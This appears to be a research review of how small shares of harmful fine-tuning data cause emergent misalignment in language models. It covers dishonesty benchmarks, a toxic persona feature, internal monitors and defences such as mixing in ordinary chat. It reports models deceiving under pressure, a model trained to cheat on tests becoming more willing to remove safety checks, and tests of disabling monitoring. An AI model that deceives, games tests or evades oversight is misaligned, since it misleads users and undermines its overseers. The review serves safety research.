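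The study measured honesty with MASK, a test that puts the same question to the model twice. The first prompt is neutral and shows what the model believes, while the second pressures it to answer differently. The model is counted as dishonest if the two answers differ. For example, it may say under the neutral prompt that a product contains harmful substances, but tell a customer under the second that the product is healthy. A model can fail this test by giving in to the prompt, without the general malice that other studies look for.

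The table shows the honesty scores of Llama 3.1 8B on three parts of the test. Higher scores are better.

| Training | Provided facts | Disinformation | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched model) | 47.8 | 48.0 | 70.8 |
| Ordinary data only | 62.8 | 42.4 | 29.2 |
| With 1% bad data | 50.4 | 28.8 | 29.2 |
| With 2% | 43.1 | 28.0 | 18.8 |
| With 5% | 44.2 | 28.0 | 24.0 |
| With 10% | 39.4 | 39.2 | 17.7 |
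| With 20% | 33.9 | 27.2 | 15.6 |
| With 30% | 35.8 | 28.8 | 21.9 |

The size of the effect depends heavily on the baseline. On provided facts, Hu and colleagues' main comparison, the model trained with 1% bad data scored 20% lower than the model trained only on ordinary data. It scored slightly higher than the untouched model, although the paper's text reports an 8% decline. With 2% bad data, the score was 31% lower than that of the model trained only on ordinary data and 10% lower than that of the untouched model. On statistics, training on ordinary data alone lowered the score from 70.8 to 29.2, and adding 1% bad data did not change it further.

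The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning isolates the effect of the bad examples, and the comparison with the untouched model shows whether fine-tuning made the model less honest.

Chance could account for some of these differences. The provided-facts scores are consistent with a test of about 274 questions, which would give each score a standard error of about 3 points. The choice of questions can't explain the 12-point gap between the ordinary-data model and the 1% model, but variation between training runs might. On disinformation, the model with 10% bad data scored at least 11 points higher than the models with 5% and 20%, which is hard to explain unless the noise is large. In other experiments by Hu and colleagues, Llama scored between 49 and 57 on provided facts after training on correct answers in maths, medicine, finance or law, so a score of 50.4 would not be unusual for a model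 trained without bad data.

The evidence for Qwen2.5 7B is stronger. Hu and colleagues report that 1% bad data lowered its honesty on provided facts by 25% compared with the untouched model, and by more than 30% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The untouched model scored 58.8, so a 25% drop puts the score at about 44. But training Qwen on correct code alone also lowered the score, to 43.1, while training it on correct medical advice raised it to 74.5. Because good data can change the score this much, the 1% threshold needs to be tested in repeated runs before anyone relies on it.

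Hu and colleagues also used DeceptionBench, which checks whether a model's final answer contradicts its own written reasoning. Qwen's deception rate rose from 18.9% with ordinary data to 22.8% with 2% bad data, a difference of 7 answers out of 180. When they replaced Alpaca with another instruction dataset, Dolly, the rate was 25.2% without bad data and 24.6% with 2%. Llama's rate did not clearly rise below 30% bad data, and it fell again at 50%.

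Hu and colleagues also trained Llama on its own conversations with simulated users, some of whom held harmful views and rated its replies accordingly. The deception rate was 27.9% with no such users, 30.5% when they made up 10% of users, 28.8% at 20% and 36.5% at 100%. The rise is convincing only at much higher shares than 10%, though Hu and colleagues stress the result at 10%.

### A vision model with 10% bad data

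A newer experiment varied the share of harmful examples used to train a model that answers questions about images. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on 1,500 examples. In the harmful ones, a user asks a leading question about a photo of a person and the assistant replies with a racial stereotype. The trained model then answered 250 unrelated image questions three times each. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and only the worst of the three scores counted.

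The average score, where higher is worse, was 1.4 for the untouched model, 39.1 when 10% of the 1,500 examples were harmful, and 70.7 when all of them were. Training with 150 harmful examples therefore raised the score more than half as much as training with 1,500.

There are reasons to doubt the result at 10%. Gulati and Raval give the same score and margin of error, 39.12 ± 1.51, for this result and for a model trained entirely on harmful data with a smaller adapter. Two different runs are unlikely to agree so closely, so one of the figures may be a copying mistake. The test also has no minimum for coherence, and the judge gave 95 to one model's description of a skydiving scene that had nothing to do with the image. Gulati and Raval don't include a comparison with a model trained only on the harmless examples, so some of the 39 points may reflect general damage from fine-tuning.

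### Why the thresholds run from 1% to 75%

The table below compares the experiments. The last column gives the lowest share with a reported effect and the number of bad examples at that share.

| Study and model | Bad data | Set size | Shares tested | Outcome measured | Lowest share with an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o | Subtly wrong health advice | 6,000 | 5% and up | Malicious or unethical answers | 25% (1,500) |
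| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o | Insecure code | 6,000 | 5% and up | Malicious or unethical answers | 75% (4,500) |
| Ouyang and colleagues, GPT-4o | Wrong finance or legal answers | 6,000 | 10% to 90% | Answers rated evil | 75% (4,500), or 90% for subtle legal errors |
| Ouyang and colleagues, GPT-4o | Wrong code | 6,000 | 10% to 90% | Answers rated evil | None found |
| Hu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Wrong medical advice | 10,000 plus bad data | 1% to 30% | Honesty under pressure | 1% (100) against ordinary fine-tuning, 2% (200) against the untouched model |
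| Hu and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | Wrong medical advice | 10,000 plus bad data | 1% and up | Honesty under pressure | 1% (100) |
| Gulati and Raval, Gemma 3 4B | Racial stereotypes about photos | 1,500 | 10% to 100% | Worst of three answers | 10% (150) |

Differences in **the outcome measured** probably explain much of the low end. In Gulati and Raval's results, the model with the smaller adapter, trained only on harmful data, scored 39.1 on image questions but 1.2 on text questions. Testing it on text alone would have made a training set with 100% harmful data look safe.

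Counting the worst of three answers also makes a small effect easier to see. If each answer has a 10% chance of being bad, the chance that at least one of three is bad is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. An average score can rise because many answers get slightly worse, but the misalignment rate doesn't change unless some of those answers cross the cut-off.

The share of rule-breaking data at which misalignment shows up also depends on the test prompts. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had a judge model rate how much room each prompt leaves for an answer that is both coherent and misaligned. A question about a risky financial decision leaves plenty of room, while a request to summarise a maths passage leaves very little. After harmful fine-tuning, prompts with more room tended to get more misaligned answers, so a test full of them will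 detect misalignment at a lower share of bad data. Prompts that resemble the bad training data can have the same effect, as Dubiński and colleagues found with a model whose training data was 20% harmful fish recipes.

Using the same test for both, Wang and colleagues found a threshold of 25% for health advice and 75% for code, so differences in the outcome measured can't fully explain why thresholds vary.

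Insecure code has a weaker effect than bad advice even when it makes up the whole training set, and this alone would raise the share needed for a test to detect misalignment. Suppose that misalignment grows in proportion to the share of bad data, and that the lowest rate a test can detect is 2%. Data that produces a rate of 40% when it makes up the whole training set would reach 2% at a share of 5%, while data that produces a rate of 4% would need a share of 50%.

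Wang and colleagues give two reasons why training on code had a weak effect in their experiments. They generated the code dataset differently from the advice datasets, and models trained on it sometimes answer ordinary questions with code, which the judge doesn't count as misaligned.

The match between the training data and the test may be another reason. Askin and colleagues built 12 harmful datasets by crossing three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment spread easily between subjects but much less easily between tasks. Most of the 44 test questions that Wang and colleagues used ask for some sort of advice, so they match the training task of a model trained on bad advice but not that of a model trained on code.

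*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) supports this with an experiment that changed the format of bad data but kept its content. It compares the internal directions in which different datasets shift a model, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In a Qwen model, the direction for bad medical advice had a similarity of 0.80 with the direction for unpopular tastes in art and music, which shares its chat format, but only 0.46 with the direction for the same medical advice rewritten as code.

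The threshold for health advice may also be low partly because 10 of the 44 test questions are about health. Bad answers to those wouldn't count as emergent misalignment under the definition that Domingues and colleagues use. This overlap probably isn't the main factor, because when all the training data was wrong, Wang and colleagues found similar misalignment from every subject of advice, including car maintenance. They didn't publish how misalignment changes with the share of wrong car advice, though, so the effect of the overlap on the 25% threshold is unknown.

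Good examples in these mixtures clearly affect whether a model becomes broadly misaligned. Paulo and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B only on bad career advice, and about 295 examples were enough to misalign it. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 3,000 wrong legal answers alongside 3,000 correct ones and detected no broad misalignment. The models and tests differ, but the second study used about ten times as many bad examples, so their number alone probably doesn't decide the outcome.

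The two GPT-4o studies mixed in good data of the same kind as the bad data, so the model saw right and wrong answers to similar questions. Each correct legal answer directly counteracts the habit of giving wrong ones. Hu and colleagues instead mixed bad medical advice with general instructions, most of which don't teach the model how to answer medical questions. The model could learn to give bad medical advice and still fit the rest of the data, which might be why so few bad examples were enough to have an effect.

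*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives this idea some support. In its experiments, models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice still became misaligned when unrelated chat was added to the training data. The subject of the advice affected misalignment far more than the added chat did.

A smaller share of bad data can produce more misalignment. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fixed the training set at 970 examples and gave every bad example an inoculation prompt and every good example an ordinary one. When they tested the model under the inoculation prompt, it gave misaligned answers 15.7% of the time when 20% of the data was bad, but about 7% of the time when all of it was bad, close to the untouched model's rate. For this kind of mixture, no single share of bad data separates safe datasets from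 unsafe ones.

Of the three explanations, the kind of good data has the least direct evidence. The studies that used matched good data also used GPT-4o and tested for malice, while Hu and colleagues used general data and smaller models and tested for honesty. A direct test would mix the same bad health advice with correct health advice in one set of runs and with general chat in another, then ask all the models the same questions.

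## Why does misalignment seem to appear suddenly as the share rises?

Much of the suddenness comes from how researchers score the answers. A misalignment rate counts only answers bad enough to cross a cut-off, so a model's answers can get steadily worse as the share rises while the rate stays at zero. Measurements inside GPT-4o detected a change at a share of 5%, below the 25% to 75% at which its answers first failed the usual test.

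### How a steady change can look like a jump

Suppose that the alignment scores of a model's answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. Without bad training data the average score is 80, and each percentage point of bad data lowers it by half a point. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30. For an average score *μ*, the misalignment rate is

Φ((30 − *μ*) / 10)

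where Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below the point *z* standard deviations from its centre.

| Share of bad data | Average score | Misalignment rate | Expected misaligned answers in 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 0.00003% | 0 |
| 5% | 77.5 | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 25% | 67.5 | 0.009% | 0.07 |
| 50% | 55 | 0.6% | 5 |
| 75% | 42.5 | 10.6% | 85 |
| 100% | 30 | 50% | 400 |

The average falls at the same pace throughout, but nearly all the misaligned answers appear above 50%. A researcher who looked only at the rate would probably report a threshold between 50% and 75%, although nothing special happens to this imaginary model there. The average score would have revealed the change much sooner. At a share of 5% it is down by 2.5 points, which is five times the standard error of the difference between two sets of 800 independent answers. Finding a single misaligned answer at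 that share would take about a million attempts. (Real scores don't follow a bell curve, so the million is only an illustration.)

The same arithmetic can make an ability seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that if a test reports only whether a hidden score exceeds a threshold, its results can jump even when the score rises smoothly.

Some jumps are real, though. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures and in models' internal representations. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more relevant experiment, in which Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. Models abruptly began to memorise the facts once the biographies made up a large enough share of the mixture. The jump remained when the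 researchers measured the loss, which has no cut-off. So the toy example shows only that a threshold in the misalignment rate could be an artefact. To find out whether it is, researchers need a measure that can register small changes.

### A feature inside GPT-4o that rises at 5%

Wang and colleagues looked for such a measure in GPT-4o's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for every word or word fragment. A single number in the list is often hard to interpret, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses each list as a combination of a few recurring patterns. It approximates the activations *h* as

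*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

where *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed direction called a feature, and each *f* is how active that feature is. This autoencoder had 2.1 million features to choose from but could use only 64 at a time. Training rewards it for reproducing the activations accurately, so under that limit it tends to learn features that stand for common patterns in text. Nobody tells the network what the features mean. Researchers work that out afterwards by reading the passages in which each one is most active.

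To find the features behind emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after training on nine bad datasets. They ranked the features by how much their activity had risen on the 44 test questions and kept the top 1,000. They then added each one to the original model's activations to see which made its answers misaligned. A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. In chats, it is most active on prompts that tell the model to play a character without limits. Subtracting it from the activations of misaligned models made them behave better.

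When 5% of the training examples were bad (300 out of 6,000), the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active, but the misalignment rate was still 0%. This was true for both insecure code and subtly wrong health advice. The judge in these experiments rates answers from 1 to 5, and only a 4 or 5 counts as misaligned, so answers could have worsened from 1 to 3 without changing the rate.

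Adding the feature to the original model made the bad advice in the training sets easier to predict, so training on that advice would tend to strengthen the feature. Adding it also made most of the good advice harder to predict, so training on that would tend to weaken the feature, and good examples outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1 at a share of 5%. The small amount of bad data may still have raised the feature because GPT-4o had written the good answers itself. It already predicted them well, so training on them may have weakened the feature only slightly.

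Another of Wang and colleagues' experiments suggests that a rise in the toxic persona feature can matter even when the measured misalignment rate is zero. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding solutions that cheat on their tests. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the feature was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. Other tests then found misbehavior that the main test had missed. The cheating model was more willing to remove safety checks and more likely to give confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have.

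### Do other internal measurements agree?

A small experiment with Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B found a similar gap between activations and behaviour. Bad medical advice made up 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the training set, and good medical advice made up the rest. The experiment measured internal change as the cosine distance, at layer 12, between each model's activations and those of a model trained only on good advice. With 5% bad advice, this distance was already 28% of its value with 100% bad advice, and with 10% it was 45%. Judges reading answers to open-ended questions noticed a meaningful change only in the models trained entirely on bad advice. After an AI agent searched for more revealing prompts, the judges noticed one from 50% upwards.

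Using good medical advice as the baseline strengthens this design, but the result is still weak evidence that the models were misaligned at 5%. Two models trained on good advice with different seeds would also differ somewhat, so part of the 28% may be ordinary variation between runs. Cosine distance also measures only how far the activations moved, and the models could have picked up the tone of the bad advice before its recklessness. The experiment used two small models from one family and one kind of bad data.

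Harmless training can also move activations far. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* compares models trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports with models trained on safe answers to the same questions. It tracks seven directions in the activations, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. In two of the four models, the safe answers caused 65% and 72% as much movement as the dangerous ones, while the misalignment rate stayed below 0.5%. The pattern of movement across the seven directions separated safe from dangerous training better than the total distance moved.

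The same study tested whether its internal monitor gives advance warning during training. The researchers had fitted the monitor to predict the misalignment rate and set it to go off when the prediction passed 6%. In 24 runs that became misaligned, it went off before the rate measured by the behavioural test passed 6% in only 4, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in 4. An accurate monitor should go off at about that point, so these results don't contradict the early rise that Wang and colleagues found.

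Studies of other internal signals during training disagree. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) reports that Arnold and Lörch saw gradient size peak well before behaviour changed. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), changes in gradient size and adapter weights were inconsistent and didn't reliably coincide with changes in behaviour. Both findings concern the number of training steps, so they provide little evidence about the share of bad data.

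### Adding a persona direction to an untouched model

Nadaf tested the link between internal change and misalignment rate more directly. Instead of fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad data, Nadaf pushed its activations towards a reckless persona while it answered questions.

To find the direction of the push, Nadaf had the model read the same response twice, once with a prompt describing the writer as someone who gives dangerously reckless guidance and once with a prompt describing a careful and helpful writer. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflects what the model had been told about the writer (and possibly small differences between the two prompts). Nadaf repeated this for medicine, finance, sport and code, which gave a persona direction for each of three layers. Nadaf then added these directions to the model's activations at increasing strength,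 where 0.1 means a push one tenth as large as a typical activation at that layer. The control was a random direction of the same size.

| Strength | Misalignment rate | Average alignment score | Average score with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 94.0 | 95.0 |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 90.9 | 95.2 |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 79.9 | 95.1 |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 61.5 | 94.8 |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 38.8 | 94.7 |

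The random direction produced no misaligned answers at any of these strengths. The persona direction showed the same delay as the toy example. At a strength of 0.15, the average score was more than 4 points below the control, but the misalignment rate was only 0.3%.

The cut-off explains only part of the curve, however. The average score, which is calculated without a cut-off, fell by 3 points between the first two strengths and by 23 between the last two, so the answers themselves worsened faster as the strength increased.

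Above a strength of 0.30, the answers lost coherence. At 0.50, fewer than 5% were coherent, so the misalignment rate dropped to 5.4%, although most of the coherent answers were misaligned. Counting the same answers differently raises the rate at 0.30 from 45.4% to 58.3% but doesn't change the overall pattern. The experiment covers one model and one random direction. It also doesn't show what share of bad data would produce a push of a given strength, so the table can't be used to plot misalignment against the share of bad data.

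### The log-probability margin

Nadaf's main measure avoids sampling altogether. For each of 195 test items, it takes a question *q*, a misaligned answer *a*⁺ and an aligned answer *a*⁻ of similar length, all fixed in advance. The log-probability margin is the average of

log *p*(*a*⁺ | *q*) − log *p*(*a*⁻ | *q*)

where *p* is the probability that the model would produce exactly that answer. A higher margin means that the misaligned answer has become more probable relative to the aligned one.

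The margin can show changes far too small to appear in a sample of answers. Suppose a model's chance of giving some harmful answer rises from one in ten million to one in 100,000. The log-probability rises by log 100, or about 4.6, but a sample of 800 answers will almost certainly contain no harmful ones before or after the change. The untouched Qwen model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts, so its misalignment rate could not fall, and could not rise until some answers crossed the cut-off. Its average margin was −79, which could move in either direction.

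Nadaf used the margin to measure the effect of the first training step. A step on insecure code raised the margin more than a step on the same code with an educational request in 69% of 75 groups of questions. The effect was small, but in the direction expected from Betley and colleagues' original results. The misalignment rate didn't show this effect even after 375 steps. It was between 1.8% and 5.2% for the models trained on insecure code and between 4.5% and 8.0% for those trained on the educational version, the reverse of the expected order.

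The margin also responds to changes unrelated to misalignment. By the end of training, insecure code had raised it by 39.5 on average, but the educational version had raised it by 35.0. The first training step on harmless chat moved it more than the first step on insecure code. A rise in the margin is therefore weak evidence of misalignment unless it is compared with the rise from matched good data, and the same is true of the distances in the Llama experiment.

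### Persona or closeness to the training data?

These internal measurements fit an explanation that Nadaf shares with Wang and colleagues. During its original training on large amounts of text, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character. Later training on bad advice in one subject strengthens a harmful character, because such a character would give that advice. That character then affects the model's answers on every subject.

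The best evidence for this view comes from experiments that manipulate the persona directly. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested four open models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening single features. Weakening features returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates. Nadaf removed the persona directions from the activations throughout training on bad financial advice, and the misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing random directions left it at 27.5%. But the model without the persona directions also stopped giving bad financial advice, so the intervention may have prevented it from learning to play any bad character.

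*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* argues that misalignment spreads more to test prompts that more closely resemble the training data, as measured in the model before fine-tuning. It rejects the idea of a single misalignment direction that works for every dataset. The researchers averaged the activations for the training prompts and measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from that average. After fine-tuning, closer prompts got more harmful answers. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, compared with close to zero for the same models before fine-tuning.

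The correlation probably looks stronger than it would for single prompts, because the researchers averaged harm scores over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances and reported the layer that gave the best result. For the three advice datasets, prompts closer to the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. Prompts closer to the insecure code data didn't tend to be more open-ended, but the link between distance and harm still held.

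A second experiment gives more direct evidence against a single misalignment direction. The researchers trained an OLMo model on bad medical advice, and its misalignment rate was 4.5%. Removing that model's own misalignment direction from its activations lowered the rate to 1.3%. Removing a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. If both datasets had strengthened the same direction, removing either version should have lowered the rate.

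Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of datasets. Nadaf found that three misaligned models had moved in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. All three had been trained on advice, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* also finds high similarity between models trained on advice. Its low similarities are between models trained on advice and models trained on code. Wang and colleagues also found that insecure code activated a different mix of features from bad advice, although the toxic persona feature rose in both.

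The persona may also be less consistent than the word "persona" implies. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained a Qwen model on six kinds of bad data. Among the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned AI systems.

Both explanations can be partly true. Training could strengthen a harmful persona that becomes more active when a prompt resembles the training data. The stronger persona view, that the model simply switches character, is harder to defend because when *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* told untrained models to act evil, the harm in their answers had no consistent relation to distance from the training data.

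### What each view predicts for very small doses

If the persona view is right, a small share of bad data should shift the model slightly towards harmful answers on all subjects. The misalignment rate would stay at or near zero because few answers would cross the cut-off. But a more sensitive measure, such as the log-probability margin, should rise even for questions far from the training data. The shift could be too small to matter in practice. At the lowest strength in Nadaf's experiment, the average alignment score was only one point below the control.

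If the spread of misalignment depends on how closely a prompt resembles the training data, a small dose of bad examples should first affect the prompts most like them. A misalignment rate of zero on very different questions could then mean that the model has hardly changed on them, and collecting more answers to those questions wouldn't reveal the problem. A developer would need to test prompts similar to the bad examples. This is an inference, because *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* didn't vary the dose.

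The evidence at low shares gives each view some support. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active on general questions when only 5% of the training data was insecure code. This is hard to explain by closeness alone, because those questions are far from programming. But as the share of insecure code increased, the model's own code became less secure before the broader misbehaviour appeared.

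## Does adding ordinary good data prevent or reverse the effect?

Adding a few hundred ordinary chat examples to a bad dataset can remove most of the broad misalignment that the usual test detects, even though the model still learns the bad behaviour in the dataset. Training on good data afterwards can also reverse the misalignment. It is less clear how far either result extends beyond the usual test, because the length of the test prompts and training answers can change the outcome.

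### Mixing ordinary chat into bad advice

The main evidence comes from Kaczér and colleagues, who studied what a company could do if customers fine-tune its models on data that looks innocent. They added harmless chat to each set of 5,400 bad examples and spread it evenly through the training. The chat came from WildGuardMix, a mostly synthetic collection of requests and answers on many subjects. The table shows the misalignment rates for Qwen2.5 7B, with the number of added examples in brackets.

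| Bad data | No chat | 1% (54) | 5% (270) | 20% (1,080) | 50% (2,700) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 19.75% | 12.67% | 4.42% | 3.13% | 0.52% |
| Legal advice | 25.29% | 12.42% | 2.33% | 0.71% | 0.62% |
| Security advice | 26.25% | 13.92% | 1.38% | 0.62% | 0.38% |
| Insecure code | 4.01% | 1.38% | 0.58% | 0.50% | 0.21% |

Adding 5% chat lowered the rate by 78% for medical advice and by 95% for security advice. At that level, one training example in 21 was chat. Each batch held 16 examples, so more than half of the training steps included at least one chat example.

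Adding chat data kept the bad advice from spreading to other subjects but hardly changed the model's answers to medical questions. On medical questions held back from training, the model gave misaligned answers 51.7% of the time without chat data and 50.8% of the time with 50% chat data. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a success, because they wanted a defence that doesn't stop customers from teaching a model new behaviour.

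By that standard, chat data did better than a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions. The penalty lowered the misalignment rate for medical advice to 1.58%, but the model also learned less from the medical data. When the researchers tried to teach a model arithmetic in which plus and times swap meanings, it got nothing right with the penalty and 28.5% right with 5% chat data, close to the 30% it reached with no defence.

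The larger Qwen2.5 32B showed the same pattern from a higher starting point. After training on bad medical advice, its misalignment rate fell from 35.4% with no chat data to 26.8%, 11.3%, 3.2% and 1.3% as the amount of chat data rose. Each result comes from a single run, but chance is unlikely to produce such large falls on four datasets and two models.

Adding chat data made the smaller model less coherent. With bad medical advice alone, 11% of its answers were incoherent, and with 50% chat data almost 30% were. The rise in incoherence can't explain the fall in misalignment. Even if the published misalignment rates are percentages of all answers, the share of coherent answers that were misaligned fell from about 22% without chat data to 0.7% with 50% chat data. The larger model lost little coherence, and its incoherence rate stayed below 10% with every amount of chat data.

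Some of the lost coherence probably came from training the model to imitate another writer's style. When Kaczér and colleagues kept the chat prompts but had the original model write the answers, the smaller model's incoherence with 50% chat data fell by about half, to 14.5%. Its misalignment rate was 0.62%, so the chat data still protected against misalignment about as well as before.

### Choosing the good examples

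Kaczér and colleagues also looked for chat examples that protect a model better than random ones. They scored each candidate by how much harder a misaligned model finds it to predict than an aligned model does. They measured this with each model's loss on the answer. (Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of this loss.) If *L*ₐ is the loss of the aligned model and *L*ₘ is the average loss of several misaligned ones, the score of an example is

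*s* = (*L*ₘ − *L*ₐ) / (*L*ₐ + *ε*)

The small constant *ε* keeps a score from becoming extremely large when *L*ₐ is close to zero, as it can be for short answers. Ignoring *ε*, an answer with a loss of 1.0 for the aligned model and 1.5 for the misaligned ones scores 0.5, while one with losses of 2.0 and 2.5 scores only 0.25.

The score is a useful guide because training most strongly corrects whatever makes its examples improbable. As a model drifts towards broad misalignment, its loss on a high-scoring example rises, so the next training step on such an example pushes it back. An answer that aligned and misaligned models predict equally well doesn't have this effect, even if the answer is good.

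To imitate a provider facing unfamiliar data, the researchers never used a misaligned model trained on the dataset they were defending against. To defend against insecure code, they used models trained on bad medical, legal and security advice. They also removed refusals because training on many of them had made answers to general questions less coherent. Refusals had made up much of the top of the ranking because misaligned models often fail to refuse harmful requests.

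The table compares random and selected chat when each made up an extra 5%.

| Bad data | 7B, random | 7B, selected | 32B, random | 32B, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 4.42% | 1.48% | 11.33% | 7.89% |
| Legal advice | 2.33% | 0.79% | 3.21% | 4.01% |
| Security advice | 1.38% | 1.26% | 5.26% | 5.68% |
| Insecure code | 0.58% | 0.30% | 0.83% | 0.33% |

In the smaller model, selection helped on every dataset, though barely for security advice. It also prevented most of the loss of coherence. After training on bad medical advice with 50% selected chat, 12% of the model's answers were incoherent, compared with almost 30% with random chat. In the larger model, selected chat was slightly worse than random chat for legal and security advice at 5%, but better on all four datasets at 50%.

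In the larger model, selected chat worked much better with the refusals removed. With refusals left in, 5% selected chat gave misalignment rates of 13.8% for legal advice and 14.4% for security advice, far worse than random chat. This is probably because the test questions are harmless, and examples of refusing dangerous requests teach the model little about how to answer someone who is bored or needs money.

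### Why unrelated chat can do more than correct answers

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, 4,500 correct health answers did not prevent 1,500 subtly wrong ones from causing misalignment. But 270 unrelated chat examples removed most of the misalignment caused by 5,400 pieces of bad medical advice in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments. We would expect the opposite if good data worked by outnumbering bad data.

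Ordinary chat data may teach the model where the bad behaviour stops. A model can fit bad medical advice by becoming worse on every subject or only on medicine. The bad data is consistent with either, because it contains only medical questions. But a model that answers everything badly will predict ordinary chat poorly, while one that answers badly only on medicine can fit both datasets.

Adding correct health answers to wrong ones can't teach the model to limit bad advice to health questions. Both kinds of answer cover the same subject, and nothing in the question indicates which kind will follow. The model can fit the mixture by giving bad advice some of the time, and the data still contains no example of how to answer a question about boredom or politics.

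This also suggests why a small amount of chat might be enough. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that broad misalignment takes a smaller change to a model's weights than misalignment confined to one subject. Suppose that this gives the broad solution an advantage *δ* in training, and that each chat example adds *c* to its loss. With *n* chat examples, training favors the confined solution once *nc* exceeds *δ*. If *δ* is small, *n* can be small too, even when the bad examples far outnumber the chat. Real training is more complicated, but if the model had learned the confined solution, we would expect its rate of bad medical advice to stay nearly unchanged, as it did.

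The two studies used different models, judges and mixing designs, so the contrast may be smaller than it appears. The explanation also implies that a model that has learned to misbehave in certain contexts may still do so when a prompt resembles the bad data, as Dubiński and colleagues found.

Hu and colleagues' honesty results fit less well, because 10,000 ordinary instruction examples apparently didn't offset 100 pieces of bad medical advice. Ordinary instructions rarely pressure a model to mislead someone, so they may offer less protection on a test that applies such pressure.

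### The length of the test prompts

Adding unrelated chat data did not prevent misalignment in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) investigates why studies disagree about this. Its experiments used Qwen2.5 7B and 32B, the same sizes Kaczér and colleagues used.

Much of the disagreement came from the test, in which longer prompts substantially changed the measured misalignment in models of both sizes. No single property of the added data explained the disagreement.

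The usual test questions are a sentence or two long, so Kaczér and colleagues' low misalignment rates describe how a model answers short prompts. They may not hold when a user pastes in a long contract and asks for advice. If adding ordinary chat data mainly prevents misbehaviour on prompts that resemble ordinary chat, testing with short questions would make it look more effective than it is. A provider whose customers send long prompts should test with long prompts before relying on the 5% figure.

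Kaczér and colleagues asked all their models the same questions, and the models trained with chat data answered them much better, so the length of the prompts doesn't undermine that comparison. The dispute is over how widely the improvement applies.

*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* also identifies a region in the model's activations that predicts whether a set of good data will reduce misalignment. Rewriting harmless data to fall inside this region substantially reduced misalignment in both models. Two sets of equally good answers could therefore differ greatly in how well they protect a model, because their form matters as well as their content.

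The test also has a problem at low misalignment rates. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, counted as misaligned under the usual method after training on several real, harmless datasets. Some of the misalignment that remains after adding chat may therefore be a false alarm. Kaczér and colleagues' secure-code baseline of 1.3% is higher than the rate of any 7B model trained on insecure code with at least 5% chat. Below about 1%, it is hard to tell whether more good data still helps.

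### Mixing in a model's descriptions of itself

If bad training data changes the character that a model plays, good data about that character might protect the model better than general chat data. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model. The researchers had noticed that misaligned models often describe themselves inconsistently. When they asked such models "Who are you?" 100 times, most gave many different answers and often failed to name their real developer.

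They created the protective data by asking the original GPT-4.1 questions about itself, then mixed its answers into a dataset of unpopular tastes in art and music. The answers made up between 1% and 33% of the combined set. (Reaching 33% means adding 50% to the original data, which matches the top of Kaczér and colleagues' range.) They measured misalignment with the usual 8 questions, a test of truthfulness, and two tests in which the model can disable a monitoring system or frame a colleague.

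The self-descriptions generally reduced misalignment more than the same fraction of ordinary chat did, and more than an inoculation prompt that called the model evil. Combining the self-descriptions with that prompt worked better than either alone. The model with both defences still picked up the unpopular tastes, so the defences hadn't simply stopped it from learning.

This comparison covers one model and one dataset, which contains nothing harmful. Tagade and colleagues found that self-descriptions helped less with insecure code. They attribute this to GPT-4.1 still describing itself consistently after training on that code. They suggest that how a model describes itself predicts whether this defence will work, but two datasets are too few to establish that.

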